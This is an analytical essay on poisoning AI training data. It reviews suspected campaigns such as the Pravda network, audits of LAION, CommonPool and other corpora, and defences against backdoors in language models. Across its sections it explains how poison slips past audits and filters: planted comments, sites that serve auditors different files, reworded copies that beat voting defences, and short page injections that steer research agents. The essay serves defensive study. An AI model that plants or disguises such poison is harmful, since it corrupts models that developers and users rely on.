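To show that a campaign has poisoned a model, an investigator needs evidence that its organizers wanted to change models, that its material was in the training data, and that the model behaves differently as a result. News reports often don't distinguish training from live search. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so a false page can change an answer without changing the model.

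Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with himself first. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Despite the title, they almost certainly found the page through search rather than training, since training a large model takes weeks.

Attacks through search can still do harm, including attacks on *deep-research agents*, which search many pages and write a report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 words on a retrieved page could make such agents recommend spam or scams fairly consistently, according to Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?*, a Polish news article. A search company can block the page and stop the effect the same day, but a developer who finds the same material in a trained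 model has no such quick fix.

### Campaigns against AI companies

In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers say they aim to feed damaging data, mostly code with deliberate errors, to AI companies' crawlers. Its members reportedly include people who work for large American AI companies. There is no public evidence that any developer kept the code in a training set or that it made any model worse.

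Making a model worse at everything, as Poison Fountain wants to do, is one of the harder aims to achieve because general damage depends on the share of poison in the data. Public code also already contains many accidental mistakes. The group would therefore have to supply a noticeable part of the code a developer trains on, or make its errors much more harmful than ordinary ones.

By August the protest had grown. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community, founded in January, that had 46,000 followers. In its best-known success, an AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Forsal.pl reports that the summary may have taken the claim from Reddit, where users had deliberately spread it. This was probably another effect of live search.

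Reddit posts could also reach training data. Forsal.pl notes that a 2024 agreement lets Google train models on them, and that OpenAI has a similar agreement. But developers can filter the posts they receive, and a joke that thousands of people discuss openly is easy to find. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's aims and possible dangers but gives no example of a trained model that the movement has changed.

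### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The AI Incident Database lists 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, with 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing original articles.

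The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was aimed at AI systems more than at human readers, and called this "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab considers the intent almost certain. The inference seems reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody has published instructions or a statement from the people who run the sites.

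There is better evidence that the material reaches web crawls. DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Some developers also remove these pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports filtering out the network's domains, and the model's developers knew of no earlier model for which state propaganda had been filtered in this way.

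DFRLab couldn't test the network's effect on a model because it used Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda to see whether it would continue them. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

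The RT result is strong evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, though the model could have learned it from copies elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the story when someone asks about Ukraine. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because models usually can't reproduce a page that appeared only once or twice in their training data. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

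DFRLab's evidence does not justify its prediction that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl will almost certainly skew future models. Post-training removed most of the planted preference from Graf and colleagues' largest model, and the Pravda pages make up a far smaller share of the data than the poisoned text did in that experiment. The prediction is more plausible for obscure topics and smaller languages, where a few thousand pages may be a large part of the relevant training data.

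Studies disagree about how often the network's claims appear in chatbots' answers. Meduza (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found them in 33% of the answers from ten chatbots. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but NewsGuard wrote about the data that chatbots retrieve. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

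Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases mostly to a lack of better sources on narrow topics. Their study was small. Its rate and NewsGuard's measure different things, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread. Neither study can show whether a false answer came from training, because the chatbots could search the web.

### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning requires an intention to change how a model behaves. Someone who adds an insult to a Wikipedia article to annoy readers is a vandal, even if a snapshot preserves the edit and a model learns from it. The same edit is frontrunning poisoning if the person times it to appear in the snapshot in order to influence models trained on it.

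Like ordinary vandalism, propaganda written for people does not count as data poisoning. RT probably wrote its 2023 article for human readers, although a model later memorised it. Lawfare makes a similar distinction between false stories that reach AI systems as a side effect and deliberate attempts to corrupt them. Most of what the Pravda network publishes was also written for people, but the mass copying of it may count as poisoning if the purpose is to reach models.

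An artist's motive is easier to sympathise with, but Nightshade fits the definition of poisoning because its images are meant to corrupt what a generator produces for other people. Altering a picture only so that a model learns nothing useful from it is closer to protecting one's own work. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, observes that a common definition leaves out motives, and doubts that poisoning works as resistance to companies that exploit creative work.

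Accurate information is the most awkward case. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates influence language models. The edits are factual and have survived Wikipedia's normal review, and the researchers disclose that they belong to animal-welfare organisations. This isn't poisoning if the editors only wanted better articles. But if someone made the same edits to shape future models, the literal definition of poisoning would include them, along with any company that publishes a correct manual in the hope that chatbots will learn it. That definition is too broad to be useful. A better one would also require deception, such as false content, a hidden trigger or a swapped image that the developer would reject if they knew about it.

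A developer can't tell from a false sentence whether it came from a propagandist, a joker or someone who believed it, and the model will learn from it the same way in each case. Removing only deliberate poison would therefore leave much of the harm in place.

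## Why web-scale image and text collections are hard to audit

Since 2021, researchers have examined several large web collections and found pornography, images of child abuse, passports and vast amounts of spam. They were looking for harmful or private material, and very few have looked for poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues searched for swapped images, but in LAION-400M they could check only a small part of what had changed. Methods that find common or already known material are poorly suited to finding a few hundred documents written to look ordinary.

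### Three kinds of audit

People use "audit" for three jobs. In a content audit, researchers look for material that is illegal, private, offensive or false. In an origin audit, they try to find out who made each item and on what terms others may use it. In a security audit, they try to find out whether someone planted or altered items to change the models trained on them.

Passing a content audit is very weak evidence that a collection is secure. Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces photographs of one make of car with photographs of another. The new pictures are legal and show nothing private, and the attacker may even own the copyright. The only problem is that the pictures no longer match their captions, and web captions are often wrong anyway. Failing an audit is equally weak evidence of an attack, since a collection full of obscene pictures may contain nothing that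 anyone planted to influence a model.

The origin of a dataset's contents is harder to establish than it looks, because the dataset's licence may not cover them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, an index dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions. Its licence allows commercial use of the list of image addresses and captions, but doesn't cover the images themselves. An item's web address doesn't reliably show its origin either, because someone can plant a comment on a reputable news site.

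A security audit usually needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as what a page contained a year earlier or who owned the domain when the crawler visited. Without that evidence, an auditor may notice a strange pattern but can't tell whether anyone put it there on purpose.

### How much reading a sample requires

The obvious way to check something too large to read is to read a random part of it. Suppose a dataset has N documents, an attacker planted 250 of them, and an auditor reads n at random. Each planted document has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 stay out is very nearly

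(1 − n/N)²⁵⁰

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, the probability of drawing none has to fall to 0.05, which happens when n/N is about 0.0119. With one billion documents, the auditor must read about 11.9 million. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of poison, assuming one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Planted documents among one billion | Documents to read | Time for one reader |
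|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 100,000 | about 30,000 | 3 months |
| 2,500 | about 1.2 million | 10 years |
| 250 | about 11.9 million | 99 years |

A hundred people could do ninety-nine years of reading in a year. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $4 million, which a large developer could afford.

The bigger problem is that the readers must recognise a planted document when they see one. The sample of 11.9 million would contain only about three on average. If a reader recognises one planted document in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large, and the work takes nearly 1,000 years. If readers also wrongly suspect one harmless document in 10,000, they will report about 1,200 false alarms along with the three real cases, and someone has to investigate each one. Software reads much faster than people, but it has the same difficulty recognising planted documents.

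Random sampling works well for estimating how common something is. A few thousand random pages are enough to estimate the share of pornography in a crawl if it makes up several percent of the pages. Most published audits make estimates of this kind or search for things that somebody has already identified.

### LAION-400M

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They typed everyday words such as "Indian", "aunty" and "big" into the dataset's public search page and got back pornographic images, some of which depicted rape. The search software might have caused some of these results by ranking such images too highly, so they also downloaded the captions and addresses of all 413.9 million entries and counted how often a few ordinary words appeared with sexual terms. They compared these counts with the labels that LAION's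 own software had given the images.

| Word in the caption | Entries | Also contained a sexual term | Of those, labelled unsafe by LAION | Of those, labelled unlikely to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 4,013 |

LAION estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe for work. Its software labelled only 1.4% of the suspicious entries for "Desi" as unsafe, and 79% as unlikely to be unsafe.

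The count is rough, though, because the list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and a plain text search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel". Some of the disagreement with LAION's labels may therefore come from harmless pictures. The search page is better evidence than the table that the dataset contained a lot of pornography. The table is more useful as evidence that two simple automatic checks can disagree about thousands of images. Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures with obscene captions, which an image-only filter would keep.

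### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery began in September 2023 when, according to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in image descriptions alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

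Thiel relied mainly on hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Thiel started with the entries that LAION's software had labelled unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then looked for similar images near the confirmed ones in the dataset, and also used automatic classifiers.

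404 Media reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries and called the 1,008 images "a significant undercount". That seems right, because the team examined only about half a percent of the dataset and chose where to start using LAION's labels, which had looked unreliable in the earlier dataset. PhotoDNA also recognises only images that investigators have already catalogued, and it can't check a picture whose link no longer works.

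LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes of known files and links. These hashes and others from Thiel matched 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION removed all the matching links without opening them.

LAION calls the 2,236 matched links a strict upper bound and says this refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of illegal images. The figure is an upper bound only on how many of the matched links still lead to illegal material, since many are probably dead. The dataset could contain more illegal images, because LAION compared exact hashes and would have missed known images that a website had resized, as well as any that nobody had reported. The result also depended heavily on who supplied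 the hashes. The Canadian organisation's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, while the British one's 2.2 million produced 18.

LAION concludes that current filters aren't reliable enough on their own and recommends that other dataset makers also use lists of known illegal images. This is good advice for illegal images, because specialists have spent years compiling those lists. No comparable list exists for poisoned data, and an attacker can make new poison for each attack. The hashes that LAION computed in 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' paper on poisoning, don't show that an image was harmless when it was hashed.

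### Personal data in CommonPool

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to read the text inside the images and to flag names, identity numbers and other personal details. They then checked the flagged entries by hand, because the software often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers.

Their search for résumés shows how much work remained after the automatic steps:

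1. Keywords such as "curriculum vitae" in the text of the images led to 3,770 entries.
2. Of those images, 3,634 were still available.
3. The researchers judged that 805 showed a readable résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously invented.
4. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news report that matched the person on at least three details.

They estimate from the last figure that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people with a public online presence. They also found credit cards, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates.

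CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by using a face detector to find and blur faces. To test this, the researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and checked the ones where only the second detector found a face. They confirmed 854 images with real faces. At that rate, the full dataset has about 109 million images with unblurred faces that the first detector missed entirely, although most of those faces are tiny. The first detector had found faces in about 25,000 of the same images, so it missed relatively few, but even a small error rate leaves millions of errors in a dataset this large.

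The sample was large enough to estimate the number of résumés in CommonPool, but it would be poorly suited to finding poisoned images. If someone had planted 250 of them, a random 0.1% sample would contain none 78% of the time.

### Text

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed look at a large English web collection. It examined C4, a filtered version of a single Common Crawl snapshot, and found a lot of text from unexpected sources, including patents and US military websites. It also found questions from tests used to evaluate language models, as well as machine-translated text. A model trained on a test's questions can score well by memorizing them.

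Researchers who examined what one dataset's filters had removed found that a blocklist of forbidden words had disproportionately deleted text by and about minorities. An auditor who looks only at the finished dataset can't see this kind of error. Such errors also make stricter filtering a less attractive response to poisoning, because every additional rule can delete legitimate text.

How much bad material an audit finds depends partly on the definition. Birhane and colleagues cite a study by Luccioni and Viviano, who estimated that hate speech made up 4% to 5% of Common Crawl. Their estimate rose to about 18% when they counted everything with at least one hateful phrase. A developer deciding whether a crawl is acceptable would draw different conclusions from the two figures.

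In a more recent audit of Chinese text, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined eleven open collections and six Common Crawl snapshots. They trained a tokenizer on a small sample of each. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, so phrases that spammers repeat become single tokens. A language model then sorted the tokens into categories such as pornography, gambling and normal content, using web search results to help interpret slang.

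The researchers count everything outside the "normal" category as pollution. Pollution made up 83% of the measured tokens in OSCAR, 25% in mC4 and less than 1% in five collections whose makers had filtered more carefully or chosen Chinese sources they trusted. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, the share was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026.

Zhang and colleagues write that 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot is adult content, but they counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, while spam repeats long stock phrases, so the measure probably exaggerates the share of spam in the text. The categories also include the name of a popular mobile game and the phrase "watch online", which appear on many ordinary pages. The comparison between collections is more trustworthy than any single percentage because the method was the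 same for all of them. The changes between years are less certain because each year's figure comes from one monthly crawl.

The method needs little compute because it looks for repetition. On a 0.25% sample, it ran 148 times faster than on the full collection, and its category estimates were off by about 4%. But the sample missed almost a quarter of the tokens that the full collection produced. This hardly matters for estimating the amount of spam, but a backdoor trigger that appears in 250 out of a billion documents would probably be too rare to become a token even in the full collection.

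### A complete review of a smaller dataset

People can miss problems even in a much smaller collection that is public and easy to store, such as RVL-CDIP. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices, and has been the standard test for document-sorting software since 2015. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026).

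About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The researchers first had to define the categories, because the dataset's makers had never published definitions. They also found sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. At a minute per page, one person could read the whole dataset in a little over three years, but it was in use for more than a decade before anyone published a full review.

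The finding most relevant to security involves identification codes that lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. The codes happened to reveal something about the type of document, and a classifier that saw only features of the codes was right 69% of the time. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, the accuracy of one of the best models fell by 11 percentage points. Nobody added the codes to influence a model, but they worked a little like a trigger. Each code looks normal on its page, so someone checking labels one page at a time could easily overlook it. An auditor would find the pattern only by comparing pages or testing a model without the codes.

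### The audited copy may not be the trained copy

Some images in an index dataset may no longer be available when an auditor tries to download them. Hong and colleagues could not download 21.4% of the images in their sample. These images had all been available two years earlier, when the makers compiled the list. Someone may have trained a model in 2023 on images that an auditor in 2025 can no longer see.

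Missing files were the most common cause, at 35.4% of the failures. The server refused permission in another 19.0%. Some of the refused images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the websites had probably recognised the download tool and blocked it. An attacker who controls a website could use the same kind of detection to show an auditor a harmless picture and send developers a different one.

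Published hashes help, but Carlini and colleagues note that an exact hash can't distinguish an attack from harmless changes, such as a website resizing, cropping or recompressing a picture. Developers can either discard every changed image and lose some good data, or find another way to judge the changes.

### Material that auditors may not look at

Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, even for research. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that its researchers viewed none. They relied on hashes and on the few organisations that can check the matches. This protects researchers, but other teams can't easily repeat the audit. For the same reason, LAION can't say how many of its 2,236 matches were illegal or still online.

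Publishing the results of an audit is also difficult, because a list of the removed links would help people find the illegal images. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from the less strict version of its dataset, mostly because they combined a high unsafe score with suspicious keywords. This hides the illegal links among millions of others, and anyone with an old copy can still compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed.

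Auditors need to take similar care with private information. Hong and colleagues kept their images on a secure server and changed details in the examples they published so that readers couldn't trace the people in them.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove existing copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that no central authority hosts the images in such a dataset, so nobody can clean every copy. A second article in Fortune (2023) reports that the Observatory called on people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them. Nobody can check how many did. The withdrawal also made later audits harder, because the search page for LAION's images is no longer online and researchers now have to run the software themselves.

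### Other languages

Most audit tools work best in English, and Hong and colleagues analysed only English text. The worst problems may be in other languages. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages, which found that more than 10% of the material was pornographic for 11 languages. For pairs of English and Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, the figure was 24%. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites work by Kreutzer and colleagues, who found texts labelled with the wrong language in several multilingual web collections.

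A list of forbidden words compiled from one collection would also miss most of the spam in another. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens that Zhang and colleagues found in the eleven Chinese collections, 96% appeared in only one collection. Spammers change their vocabulary every year, and some of their terms combine harmless words. For example, the Chinese for "Philippines" and an abbreviation for applying to a doctoral programme together form the name of a gambling brand, so an auditor who doesn't know the brand would see two normal words.

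### Inherited filters and secret datasets

*What Carries Forward?*, following earlier surveys of data selection, distinguishes where a developer got its data from what it trained on. Filtering may remove more than nine-tenths of a crawl, as it did for Olmo 3. If a developer says only that its text came from Common Crawl, outsiders don't know which part it kept.

Documentation also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a fully auditable training run on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The developers took four public collections and relied on the quality filters already applied by the collections' makers. They added only three simple filters, which dropped empty documents, web pages with low scores for educational value, and code files that were too large or had restrictive licences. They didn't remove duplicates between the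 two web collections. This is a sensible way to build a small open model, but a planted document that passed an earlier filter would probably enter this dataset too, because nobody checked for it again.

Outsiders can't begin to audit a secret dataset. OpenAI never released the 400 million pictures and captions it used to train CLIP. Birhane and colleagues learned how OpenAI had put the captions together only from a reply one of the dataset's creators posted on GitHub. LAION built LAION-400M partly as an open substitute for OpenAI's dataset.

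### What open datasets make possible

LAION and others reply that these problems are a reason to keep datasets open, because anyone can inspect an open dataset and a mistake that one person reports can be fixed for everyone. The record supports this to a fair extent. Birhane and colleagues needed only a public search page and a file of captions to show what LAION-400M contained. The tip that led to the Stanford investigation came from someone who had seen the public descriptions of images. Dodge and colleagues could study what C4's filters deleted because the crawl and the filter rules were available.

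Outsiders found illegal images in LAION-5B and passports in CommonPool because they could search those collections. Their findings don't show that open datasets contain more of this material than secret ones. Secret datasets that draw on the same web may well contain similar material, although a company with more money could also have filtered it better. Bad publicity may discourage openness, and Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could lead developers to disclose less for fear of legal trouble.

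Search tools have made inspection much easier. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) notes that dataset makers typically describe how they built a collection but not what it contains. The paper introduces software that counts and searches the contents of very large text collections, so researchers can compare them in the same way. Indexing text at this scale is slow but feasible. Zhang and colleagues cite a project that took 99 days to index 83 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

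A searchable index of training data is most useful for security after something has gone wrong, because investigators need a suspicious phrase or website to search for. If a deployed model behaves strangely whenever a certain phrase appears, an investigator can find every training document that contains the phrase and trace those documents to their websites. DFRLab did something similar when it counted the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl.

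Open access to a dataset also helps only if someone audits it, and the incentive to do so is weak. People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times by the time Hong and colleagues published their audit, and each user could reasonably hope that somebody else had checked the contents. The incentive to run a security audit is even weaker, because a researcher who finds nothing can't say whether the dataset is clean or the search was inadequate.

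## Filtering, detecting and removing poison

Developers can filter out poison before training, limit its effect during training, or look for a backdoor in the finished model. Filters can catch crude poison but often miss a planted document that reads normally. The best-known method with a mathematical guarantee would ruin a large model if used for pretraining. Detectors for finished models look more promising. One found 36 of 41 poisoned models without knowing the trigger, but the backdoors were fairly simple and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

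### Removing unusual examples

Data sanitisation removes training examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an example resembling the clean data should hardly change what the model learns, so an attacker has to plant examples that differ from that data. The developer can therefore score how unusual each example is and discard, say, the most unusual 5%.

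"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested five filters that remove suspicious training examples, using simple linear classifiers for spam and film reviews. One filter removes examples that are far from the average of their class, and another removes those that are far from their five nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks tried got past the filters, but new attacks designed for the paper did. With the filters running, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

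An attacker can easily fool the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned examples close together. Six nearly identical examples each have five close neighbours, so they pass even if they are far from all the clean data. The filter based on class averages is harder to shift with a few examples. The attacker instead works out which examples it would keep and searches among them for the most harmful. Another filter removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly. The attacker gets past it by first choosing the faulty model they want, then planting examples that this model fits well.

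These attackers knew the clean data, the test examples and the training procedure, which someone posting on the web wouldn't know. But a backdoor doesn't require poison that differs much from clean text, since clean text rarely contradicts the planted link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen behavior.

### Quality filters and ordinary prose

The usual quality filters did little to stop the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. Removing duplicate documents didn't help either, probably because the software compares whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

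A developer could instead build a filter for poison. Planted chat transcripts would be the easiest target because they contain labels and markers that software can search for. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs in 32 public chat formats, which a developer could list. Their prose documents imitated changelogs, forum answers and other technical writing, so they had no common format. Filtering by the company name that served as a trigger wouldn't help much either, since most documents that mention a company are harmless.

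They also argue, though not from a filtering test, that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to teach a model some behaviour, the filter has to catch more than 90% of the poison when the attacker plants 2,500 documents, and more than 99% when the attacker plants 25,000. False alarms are less of a problem for a filter than for a manual audit. The Olmo team discarded about 96% of its crawled documents, so wrongly losing another 1% would do little harm unless the losses fell mostly on one language or group.

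Writing poison as plain text doesn't always help the attacker. Graf and colleagues planted their company preferences in three formats: with the labels "User" and "Assistant", with "Q" and "A", and without labels. Before post-training, each format shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 18 to 19 percentage points. After post-training, the shifts were 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that unlabelled poison survives post-training better. But in Hu and colleagues' agents, prose worked far better than transcripts, so the best format for an attacker probably depends on the behaviour they want to plant.

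Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text during extraction, so that the developer could drop them or filter them on their own. A good article would then no longer help a planted comment below it pass the filter. WordPress ran on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so rules for recognising its comments would cover most such pages. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier, but they tested neither idea. Dropping comments would remove some genuine discussion, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the website or writes in a forum, where the posts are the main text.

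### Partition and vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a simple one:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k separate parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example doesn't move any other.
2. The developer trains k models, one on each part.
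3. All k models classify each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned example enters only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, then r poisoned examples can't change the result as long as

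2r < n₁ − n₂

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. A trigger that does is an adversarial input, and the vote offers no protection against it.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or remove with half the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

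| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more models allows a larger lead but leaves each model with less data. With 1,200 models, each is trained on only about 50 digits, which is still enough to learn something useful. Photographs are harder to learn, and going from 50 to 250 models made the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

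For the vote to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the leading answer must be ahead by about 500 votes, so a developer needs more than 500 models even if they all agree. If 70% of the models choose the right answer and the rest all choose the same wrong one, the lead is 40% of the votes, and the developer needs more than 1,250 models.

Training needn't take more computation, because each model trains on only a small part of the data, but the models would be weak. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 12 billion, enough for a model with roughly 600 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would get 501 small models instead of one with 32 billion parameters, and running all of them for every token would take about nine times as much computation. An attacker who planted 251 different documents would still exceed the guarantee.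 Exact copies wouldn't work, because they would all go to the same part, but the attacker could easily reword them.

Partition and vote may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses models that learn from as little data as possible.

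The method is more practical for post-training, where datasets are small. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended it to models that write text. They distinguish between a guarantee that a token won't change at all and a guarantee that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for one word, 35 for another and 5 for a harmful one. Switching 13 votes can put the runner-up ahead, but it takes 29 to put the harmful word ahead of both others. The first guarantee therefore holds for up to 12 poisoned examples and the second for up to 28.

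Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's tool calls against changes to as much as 0.5% of the post-training data. In tests with real backdoor attacks, having many models vote cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. But running that many models for every answer causes a delay that the researchers haven't solved. The guarantee also covers only the post-training data, so if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may all have the same backdoor.

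### Searching for the trigger

Most methods for checking a finished model require its weights and a small set of clean data, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). One approach searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), has the suspect model generate random text to try to make it reproduce poison it memorised during training.

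*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Without being given the trigger or the planted output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

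Random text may reveal much less when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step and used texts of at most 30 tokens, so the full scanner might still have found something.

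A search for backdoors can sometimes succeed without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. This makes it easier to show that something is wrong with a model, but harder to tell which word the attacker chose.

### Inspecting weights and activations

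A developer who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare them for suspicious changes without searching for a trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the published version of such a test raised false alarms on two of six clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, while the original false-alarm rate came from models all trained with the same settings. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. These were small models, and for one model family the threshold depended on a single clean example. The test also can't find a backdoor introduced during pretraining, because both sets of weights would contain it.

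Other methods inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on activations could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained on general examples that didn't contain the trigger. But the classifiers can only detect a backdoor when an input activates it, so they are better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to checking one before release. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

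Defenders have an easier task if they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the change of language. Disabling some other features did suppress it. A developer who removes only the features that recognise the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

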